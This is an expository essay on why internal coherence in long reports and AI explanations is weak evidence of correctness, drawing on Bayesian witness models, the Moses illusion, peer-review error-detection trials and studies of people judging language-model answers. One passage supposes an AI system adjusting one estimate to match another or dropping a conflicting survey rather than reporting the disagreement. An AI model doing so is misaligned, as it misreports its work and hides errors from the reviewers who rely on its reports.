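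Later work found similar patterns. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, participants who changed their preferred decision also changed their evaluation of the facts to match. Burd and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors distorted new evidence to fit what they already believed, even after being warned not to. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) consider coherence-based reasoning overwhelmingly adaptive, even though it explains many biases. People often have to act on conflicting evidence, and settling on one interpretation lets them do so.

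Small shifts in how a reviewer rates each piece of evidence can produce a large change in overall confidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks a finding has a 20% probability of being right, and then reads four independent arguments for it that should each get a likelihood ratio of 2. The prior odds of 1 to 4 become 16 to 4, or 80%. If the reviewer has begun to favour the finding and gives each argument a ratio of 3, the odds become 81 to 4, or 95%. A reviewer can limit this effect by rating the arguments before learning which conclusion they support, as the students did at the start of the experiment. Reports make that difficult because they usually put the conclusion in the summary on page one.

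Coherence may help explain why people believe statements they have seen before. Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that people judge a statement by what its parts refer to in memory and how well those references fit together. In their account, someone who reads that Osorno is in Chile links the two in memory, and on seeing the statement again takes that link as a sign of truth. The theory competes with the usual explanation based on fluency.

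Unkelbach and Rom found support for the theory in five experiments. Among other results, people rated new statements as truer when those statements shared references with ones they had already seen. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) extends the theory to claims that people can infer from earlier ones. If the theory also holds for long texts, readers judge the later chapters of a report by references they formed in the opening ones, and a claim in chapter five can seem right because it fits what they read in chapter two.

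### When agreement supports truth

In these experiments, people became more confident in an account because its parts fit together, even though that fit justified little or no extra confidence. In other cases, agreement is excellent evidence. Philosophers have long used the example of witnesses to work out the difference, because witnesses' reports can agree for good or bad reasons.

Suppose a claim has a 10% probability of being true. Each witness asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The prior odds are 1 to 9. One report raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A second independent report multiplies them by 4 again, giving 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the second witness repeats whatever the first one says, the second report is certain to agree whether or not the claim is true. Its likelihood ratio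 is therefore 1, and the probability stays at about 31%.

| Reports asserting the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One | 4 | 31% |
| Two independent | 16 | 64% |
| Three independent | 64 | 88% |
| Two, the second certainly copied | 4 | 31% |
| Two, with a 50% chance that the second was copied | 6 | 40% |

The last row shows how much doubt about the witnesses' independence reduces the value of their agreement. If the claim is true, the probability that both witnesses assert it is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.72. If it is false, the probability is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.12. The ratio is 6, far closer to the 4 for a single report than to the 16 for two independent ones.

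Two witnesses are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one said doesn't change the probability of what the other will say. Reliable witnesses will still agree often, because the same fact guides them both. Their agreement is weaker evidence when something else links their reports, such as a conversation between them or a shared mistaken source.

In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson stresses that the witnesses must also have some credibility of their own. Agreement can strengthen the case for a claim only if the individual reports already provide some evidence for it. If each witness would assert the claim with probability 0.5 whether or not it was true, every report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a hundred reports leave the probability at 10%.

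Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different difficulty in *What Price Coherence?* (1994). A detective has good evidence that a man named Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, which removes the conflict. Adding the twin and Dunnit's guilt to the detective's beliefs makes them fit together better, but the larger set is less likely to be entirely true, just as someone is less likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Klein and Warfield conclude that making a set of beliefs more coherent doesn't in general make it more likely to be true.

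This comparison isn't entirely fair to coherence, because the second set is larger. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), compare sets of the same size that were equally likely to be wholly true before anyone reported them. Each claim comes from a different independent witness, and every witness's report has the same likelihood ratio, L. For three claims, the probability that all are true after three reports is

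a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³)

Here a₀ is the prior probability that none of the claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Each false claim makes the full set of reports L times less probable, so the terms shrink. Two invented sets of claims illustrate the consequences.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 10% |
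| Exactly two false | 0% | 80% |
| All three false | 60% | 0% |
| All true, after reports with L = 1.25 | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| All true, after reports with L = 10 | 77% | 85% |

Set A is more likely to be entirely true if the witnesses are barely reliable, and Set B is more likely to be if they are reliable. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no ranking of sets by coherence alone can always put the more probable set first. Olsson reaches a similar result with a somewhat different model. Even if a report's sources were independent and a reviewer could measure exactly how well its claims fit together, the reviewer would still need to know how reliable each claim's source was.

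### Claims that one author wrote to fit

Most of the claims in a single document aren't independent of one another. An author settles on a main finding and then writes a summary, background and recommendations that agree with it. A language model also writes each passage with earlier text as input, so a wrong figure on page 3 can shape the argument on page 30. The chapters would therefore be nearly as likely to agree if the main finding were wrong.

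Revision makes agreement even harder to interpret. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 draft reports, 700 have the right central figure and 300 have the wrong one. Half of the wrong drafts contain a mismatch, perhaps because one chapter uses an older total, and none of the right drafts do. Before revision, a draft without a mismatch has about an 82% chance (700/850) of having the right figure.

Now suppose the authors find every mismatch. If they go back to the data and correct the central figure, 850 of the 1,000 finished reports will be right. If they just change the older total to match the summary, they remove the sign of an error without fixing it, and only 700 will be right. All 1,000 reports are consistent in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from the text which revision the authors made.

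The same applies to human work. A consultant writing alone to a deadline has the same reasons to make the chapters agree, and a team can share one faulty spreadsheet. An AI system can also produce partly independent claims, for example by estimating staff numbers once from payroll records and once from a survey of managers. If the two estimates agree, that is evidence for both, provided the system would have reported a disagreement. If it would have adjusted one estimate to match the other, or dropped the survey, the second estimate adds little. A second report from the same system also adds little if it uses the same spreadsheet and repeats the same mistake.

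### What coherence can still tell a reviewer

Contradictions remain informative no matter who wrote the text, because the reviewer doesn't need to know how the author works to interpret them. If the summary gives 330 surplus posts and a table gives 290, at least one figure is wrong, unless the two use different definitions. People do rely less on wrong AI answers when the accompanying explanations are inconsistent.

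In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction in two accounts, and the totals must balance. If the clerk mistypes one entry, the totals won't match, so balanced books are some evidence that the clerk copied the amounts correctly. They are no evidence that the transactions took place, because an invented invoice entered in both accounts also balances. Likewise, a coherent report is some evidence against mistakes that would have made its chapters disagree, but not against mistakes repeated in every chapter.

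Agreement with facts from outside the report can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a reviewer has the council's audited payroll total, which the author never saw. The reviewer multiplies the report's head count by the average cost of a post and compares the result with the total. Perhaps 90% of correct head counts would come within 5% of it, but only 10% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a match would raise the reviewer's confidence in the head count from 70% to about 95%. If the author had used the same total to choose the head count, the match would be much weaker evidence.

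Connections within a report also let a reviewer apply the result of one check to other parts. For example, a reviewer who confirms the number of surplus posts has also checked the main input to every figure calculated from it.

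## Why readers miss errors in long texts

A contradiction can alert a reviewer to an error, but people often miss contradictions, even when searching for them in short texts. This is partly because people normally form a quick general picture of what a text means, then check details only as closely as the task seems to need.

Psycholinguists call this good-enough processing. Ferreira and colleagues proposed the idea in 2002, partly because people sometimes take "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog did the biting. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviewed 21 studies that tested the idea directly and found mixed evidence. In one supporting study, people read sentences in which "bank" meant a riverbank. If this was clear before the word appeared, they were consistently more likely to think of rivers when they heard the word again. If it became clear only afterwards,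 the effect appeared only when their first task had required close reading. Good-enough processing is one explanation for why readers miss errors, but the evidence that they miss them doesn't depend on it.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first studied this mistake, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. They gave people four such questions and warned them that some questions might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who had the relevant knowledge still gave the wrong answer 52.3% of the time.

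*Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) notes that Erickson and Mattson's participants read the questions aloud, so they hadn't skipped the wrong name. Yet when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, 81% didn't notice that the question should have named Noah. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. One explanation, partial matching, is that people compare a question with what they remember only until enough of it fits. Moses fits well enough because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament leader who received messages from God, while Nixon has too little in common with Noah.

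In a second study, Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true. The error rate fell to 26.5%. They had changed both the name's position and the task, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the name's prominence. Baker and Wagner later tested prominence more cleanly by placing false information in either a sentence's main clause or a subordinate one. Bohan reports that people caught 89% of the errors in main clauses and 81% in subordinate clauses, a modest difference.

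Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people catch more faulty questions when mistakes cost them money. In two experiments with 613 students, each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, 20 of them faulty, and could mark any question as unanswerable. Some students had nothing at stake. Others gained 30 euro cents for each right answer and lost 30 for each wrong one, but could choose "don't know" at no cost. The students with money at stake fell for an average of 7.78 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.92 for the others.

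More than half of that small improvement came from students choosing "don't know" more often. The number of correct answers didn't change significantly, so the money seems to have made students more cautious but not much better at spotting faults. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that laziness isn't the main cause of the illusion. A reviewer who cares about the result may therefore miss mostly the same errors as one who doesn't.

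According to some research, expertise reduces the Moses illusion, in which people answer a question without noticing that it contains a false detail. In a 2008 study by Song and Schwarz, the illusion was also weaker when the questions were harder to read, as one would expect if ease of reading discourages checking. But other effects of legibility have replicated poorly, so the study is weak evidence that making reports harder to read would help readers catch errors.

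### How a fitting context hides an error

Readers can also miss a wrong word because it fits the situation the text describes. In 1993, Barton and Sanford gave people a short story about a plane that crashed on the border between France and Spain, and asked where the authorities should bury the survivors. Bohan reports that only 33% noticed that survivors would not need burying. When the same question followed a story about a bicycle crash, 80% did. People expect to read about survivors after a plane crash, but not after two cyclists collide.

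Barton and Sanford propose that readers first connect a text to a familiar kind of situation, then quickly check whether each new word fits it. A word that passes may get little further attention. In another experiment, they replaced "survivors" with the self-contradictory phrase "surviving dead". Detection fell from 66% to 23%, presumably because "dead" fits naturally in a story about a plane crash and a burial.

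These experiments used one story and its variants, though Bohan cites later studies that repeated the "surviving dead" result. If the explanation holds for reports, readers will be more likely to miss errors that fit what they expect from a familiar type of report. Readers expect a review of council staffing to find surplus posts, so they would probably miss an inflated count of vacancies but immediately notice a claim that the council had no finance department.

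### Missing a contradiction and feeling sure

Readers who overlook an error often believe that they have understood the text. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 students to search three short texts each for contradictions. The researchers first pointed out the contradictions in a practice text. Two of the three test texts contained a contradiction, always between the last two sentences. One text, for example, described erratic changes in public opinion and then explained why opinion was stable.

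Half the students read one-paragraph texts, and the others read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the grammar of the final sentence, which presented the contradictory information either as already established ("this stability") or as new ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). Students then rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The table gives results for the 47 readers in each condition.

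| Length of text | Contradictory information presented as | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Established | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | New | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | Established | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | New | 62% | 51% |

The last column shows what Glenberg and colleagues call the illusion of knowing. They explain the effect of grammar by arguing that a phrase like "this stability" sends readers back to look for the stability, and they find the opposite. Information phrased as new gives readers no reason to look back, so they add it to what they have read.

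The extra paragraphs may have given readers more ideas to connect the final sentence to, making them less likely to compare it with the sentence just before it. When a text had no contradiction, students with longer texts wrongly reported one in the last two sentences slightly more often than the others did (19% against 15%), so they weren't just more reluctant to report contradictions.

Readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the contradiction. In the one-paragraph texts, readers gave a high rating 77% of the time when they found the contradiction and 50% of the time when they missed it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. In the longer texts, the figures were 83% and 76%, a ratio of about 1.1. The samples are small, and someone who finds a contradiction may reasonably say that the text is hard to understand. Still, a reviewer who reports following a long document without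 difficulty has given little evidence that it is free of contradictions.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar term. This saves them from having to test their understanding after every sentence. The assumption may be riskier with well-written text, because fewer obstacles prompt readers to stop and check.

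Longer texts may not always make the illusion of knowing worse. Glenberg and colleagues thought introductory paragraphs might help readers preparing for an essay exam, who would be trying to grasp how the whole text was organised. *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* (Avhustiuk, Pasichnyk and Kalamazh, 2018) cites research in which people judged their own knowledge more reliably after reading longer texts.

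Readers can miss a contradiction because they no longer have both statements in mind, or because they find a way to reconcile them. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch asked people to recall short paragraphs that contained contradictory statements. Those who had missed the contradiction often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or explained the contradiction away.

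Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with a model of comprehension in which readers give more weight to important statements. All readers do this to some extent, but in the simulation, those who miss contradictions do it too much and trust their overall interpretation, or their prior beliefs, over the sentence in front of them. Similarly, mock jurors' ratings of evidence moved towards the verdict they favoured.

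When two parts of a report don't match, the explanation a reader thinks of is sometimes correct. A table may list fewer surplus posts than the summary because it leaves out part-time staff. But a reader who finds that explanation plausible and reads on without checking it could miss a real error.

### Errors that expert reviewers miss

Journal reviewers know their field and read to find faults, so they might be expected to do much better than students. Researchers test this by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. Others now use the same method to test AI reviewers.

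Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number. In *Peer review*, Smith (1997), then the editor of the *BMJ*, which ran the trial, adds that no reviewer found more than five weaknesses and that 16% found none.

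In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

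The trial also tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a training session, another worked through a self-taught package and a third got neither. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open peer review, both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Schroter and colleagues call the effect of such short training slight. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and likewise concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

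These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. Someone who has found one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest. But that can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who were willing to see the paper published.

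Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided this problem by using a published heart trial that already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or results that couldn't both be true. One table gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the total. They asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies.

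The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies. Sixty-two percent found none, and 82% missed even the one that was noticed most often. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. Readers who spent longer or had published more papers found more discrepancies, but both relationships were weak.

Half of the participants were medical students, and the typical reader who recorded their time spent 20 minutes, so a careful expert would probably do better. But even participants who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Many participants also hadn't done what they were asked. Only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had instead compared the patient groups or thought about the conclusions, as readers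 normally do with a trial report.

Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they found errors independently. Three independent reviewers who each had a 29% chance of finding any given major error, the rate for Schroter and colleagues' first paper, would together find about 64% of them (1 − 0.71³). But some errors are much easier to see than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones, and three would probably find less than 64%. Extra readers can still find new errors. Cole and colleagues knew of only 37 discrepancies after long study of the paper, and their participants found two more.

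### The arithmetic of length

Long documents give readers more errors to miss. If a report makes n independent claims, each with probability p of being right, then

P(all n are right) = pⁿ

If a report makes 200 claims and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Such a report contains two wrong claims on average. For a 95% chance of containing none, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 3,900 claims.

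A reviewer with an hour to check the report's 200 claims has 18 seconds for each, which is one reason to check a sample closely instead. Suppose the reviewer reads everything, has a 29% chance of noticing each error, and finds none. The probability that the report contains no errors then rises from 13% to only 24%. With the 4.7% detection rate in Cole and colleagues' study, it rises to about 15%.

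Many of these errors won't affect the central findings. If those findings depend on 30 of the 200 claims, the probability that all 30 are right is about 74%. But the reviewer will have difficulty identifying those 30, since a staffing total, for example, may depend on a definition in an appendix.

Claims in a report often share a source, so treating their errors as independent is a simplification. Suppose the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group is either all right or all wrong, perhaps because one calculation produced it. If each group is 99% likely to be right, the whole report has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of being right. The average number of wrong claims per report is still two, but they occur in groups of ten, in fewer reports.

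So 13% is too pessimistic for a report whose claims share sources, but errors in such a report will be more serious when they occur. They may also be harder to notice, because figures from one faulty calculation agree with one another.

### Contradictions, false facts and omissions

A reader's chance of catching an error depends partly on what they need in order to notice it. The staffing report could contain at least three kinds of error.

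| Error | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The summary gives 330 surplus posts and a table gives 290 | Both statements, and a reason to compare them |
| False fact | The report counts some employees twice throughout | Knowledge from outside the report, or a source to check |
| Omission | The report doesn't mention that the council took over a neighbour's libraries last year | An idea of what the report should contain |

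A patient reader with no knowledge of the subject could in principle find every explicit contradiction in a document, because both statements are in the text. But the statements may be thirty pages apart, and *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes two ways schoolchildren could miss the conflict. They may not hold both statements in memory, or they may hold both and never compare them. Notes or a search function help with the first problem, while the second calls for deliberate comparison, such as checking every total in the summary against its source table.

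The number of possible comparisons between claims grows quickly as a text gets longer. Two hundred claims form 19,900 pairs, so nobody compares them all, and a reader has to guess which ones might conflict.

A text can contain false facts and still be coherent. A reader who doesn't know how many people the council employs can't find a wrong head count by reading more attentively. Even knowledge may not be enough, since most people who fall for the Moses illusion know about Noah. Bohan describes an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers in which questions about what distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted, raised detection to 70%, compared with 59% for questions about what the two have in common and 58% for irrelevant questions. Recalling the specific fact that would expose a mistake, such as the overlap between the council's vacancy list and its staff list, should therefore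 help a reviewer. General background reading may help less.

Revising a report for consistency can remove contradictions but leave false facts and omissions in place. The remaining errors are then more likely to be ones that a reader can't find from the text alone.

Readers are unlikely to notice an omission, because a missing paragraph doesn't clash with the rest of the text or introduce an unfamiliar term that might make them suspect a problem. Expert reviewers also seem to struggle to spot omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Smith describes research which found that trial reports that had passed peer review often failed to mention previous trials.

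A reviewer can prepare for omissions by listing what a report must include before opening it. Medical journals have checklists for this, but reviewers who have a checklist don't necessarily work through it. Cochrane found, from two studies covering 421 manuscripts, that emails reminding reviewers to check particular items probably had little or no effect on how complete the reporting was.

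## Experiments with people judging AI answers and explanations

In the proofreading and peer review experiments, people wrote the texts and researchers planted many of the errors. Since 2023, researchers have also tested how well people judge text from language models. A participant typically reads a question, a model's answer and an explanation, and decides whether the answer is right. The explanation gives reasons for the answer, but may not describe how the model reached it. The researchers know which answers are wrong, so they can measure separately how often participants accept right and wrong answers.

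### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The models answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. Few participants could check the answers themselves. On the exam questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time and scored about as well as the model.

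In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default. Steyvers and colleagues compared these people's estimates with the probability that each model assigned internally to its own answer, which the participants didn't see. They looked first at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. They sorted the estimates into bins and calculated

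calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

where nₘ is the number of estimates in bin m, N is the total number, and the last term is the gap between the average estimate in the bin and the share of its answers that were right. If people give a set of answers an 80% chance of being right and only half are, the error for that set is 0.30.

People's calibration error was about 0.29 for GPT-3.5's answers, whether or not they thought they knew the subject. The models' own calibration errors were much smaller. On the exam questions, people's error came mainly from overestimating how often the models were right.

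Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination. They paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated how often the right answer had the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

| Answers | People reading default explanations | The model's internal probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.602 | 0.746 |
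| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.592 | 0.781 |

If confidence follows normal curves with equal spread, these scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much information about correctness that people couldn't get from reading the explanations.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the models' explanations and the confidence expressed in them, which was low, medium or high. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

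People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

Statements such as "I am sure" also raised people's confidence, and "I am not sure" lowered it. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. But confident wording misleads people when a model uses it for both right and wrong answers.

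### What an explanation adds to an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Each of the 308 participants, all American adults, saw eight of 12 factual questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers told them that the answers came from an AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

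Kim and colleagues controlled the answers by writing them in advance. For each question, they asked ChatGPT for separate explanations of why the right answer was correct and why the wrong one was. Each explanation was one paragraph of at most 180 words. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the internet, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. The last column below averages their accuracy on right and wrong answers.

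| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, and the comparisons between rows matter more.

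Explanations increased agreement with Theta by 11 percentage points when it was right and 5 when it was wrong, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. People also rated how well Theta justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When there was an explanation but no links, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

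An explanation also made people less inclined to ask questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation or links, but only 28% did if it gave an explanation. A satisfying explanation may likewise stop a reviewer from asking the author to clarify a report.

How much harm AI explanations do depends partly on how often they are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims to check, half of them true. People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly. People who saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which was right about 78% of the claims, judged 74% correctly. But on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who saw its explanations judged only 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people with no help.

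Explanations can also help people recover from a model's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. When the system was wrong, participants who saw only its answer got 27.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw an explanation by a language model got 47.5% right. Overall accuracy was 48.5% with the answer alone and 72.5% with the explanation.

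The difference may arise because LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about information in the question itself. A reader can check each step of an explanation against that information and may spot the error in a bad step. Kim and colleagues' participants needed facts they didn't have, such as how much water skin contains. If so, an explanation should help a reviewer more with the arguments in a report than with the figures those arguments start from.

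### Contradictions as a warning

Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the explanations for right answers. In one of the three, ChatGPT answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

| Explanation for a wrong answer | Responses | Agreed with the answer | Accuracy |
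|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Inconsistent | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% |

People agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when they saw no explanation. Consistent explanations raised this by about ten percentage points. Inconsistent explanations may have lowered it by about three and a half points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Of these experiments, Kim and colleagues' comes closest to testing coherence, but they didn't manipulate it. ChatGPT happened to contradict itself on three questions, and the researchers compared participants' responses to those questions with their responses to the other nine. People might have been less inclined to believe those three wrong answers even without the contradictions. To rule this out, the researchers would need consistent and inconsistent explanations for the same questions.

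The contradictions also revealed the right answers. Participants could compare 213 million with 430 million and see that Brazil has about half the continent's people. In another case, ChatGPT answered that skin contains more water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Some participants may have rejected these answers because they had learned the correct ones, rather than because the inconsistency made them suspicious. But a reviewer who finds two different totals for surplus posts usually can't tell from the report which, if either, is right.

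Participants gave too little weight to contradictions. In this set of explanations, a contradiction always meant that the answer was wrong, yet people accepted about seven in ten of those answers. Consistency was much weaker evidence, because all 12 explanations for right answers were consistent, but so were nine of the 12 for wrong ones (a likelihood ratio of 1.33). Half of Theta's answers were right, so a consistent explanation should have raised a reader's confidence only from 50% to 57%.

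Si and colleagues also found that contradictions helped some people reject wrong explanations. They asked participants how they had reached their decisions. When people reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason was a contradiction in ChatGPT's explanation (40.7% of cases). For example, one explanation described a claim about a man's death and burial as false, then gave details that supported the claim.

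These contradictions were a few sentences apart. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the ones in their study because the explanations were short and needed no specialist knowledge. They warn that contradictions may have little or no effect in long or complex answers.

### Evidence from outside the answer

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links helped people more than explanations did. When answers came without an explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

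Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they hadn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

Links also made people more confident in their answers, including when Theta was wrong. The links Kim and colleagues used led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. If a model gives irrelevant or invented references, a reader who doesn't open them may become more confident without being better protected against wrong answers.

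Si and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with Wikipedia passages as aids for judging claims. People who read the passages judged 73% of claims correctly, about the same as those who read the explanations. But when the explanations were wrong, readers of the passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for readers of the explanations. Using the passages took longer, about two and a half minutes per claim compared with one minute for the explanations. People who got both the passages and a wrong explanation were right 43% of the time, so having the evidence didn't clearly keep the explanation from misleading them.

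### Arguments for and against an answer

A one-sided explanation gives readers reasons to accept an answer but none to reject it. Researchers have therefore tried asking a model for arguments on both sides. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of 200 question-answer pairs. AI-written arguments for an answer, against it, or both changed how plausible people found the answer. This happened even with commonsense questions, where people might be expected to trust their own judgment.

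Si and colleagues tested whether people judge claims more accurately when they see arguments on both sides. One group of 16 people saw ChatGPT's argument that a claim was true next to its argument that the claim was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanations got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims they got right.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Showing arguments on both sides raised accuracy by 21 points on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if ordinary explanations were wrong more than 14/(14 + 21), or 40%, of the time. In this experiment they were wrong 22% of the time, and overall accuracy works out to about 69% with arguments on both sides, compared with 74% with ordinary explanations.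 But if following a wrong explanation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to 14/(14 + 63), or about 18%, and arguments on both sides become the better choice at the 22% error rate in this experiment.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested both kinds of explanation on harder problems. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before answering. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. Every participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

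One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the first two columns of figures. Some published figures differ by about a point between tables.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | "False trust" | Accuracy | d′ |
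|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the AI's reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. They were as accurate as people who saw arguments on both sides, and their d′, a measure of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher. These results don't support the abstract's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides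 improve this ability.

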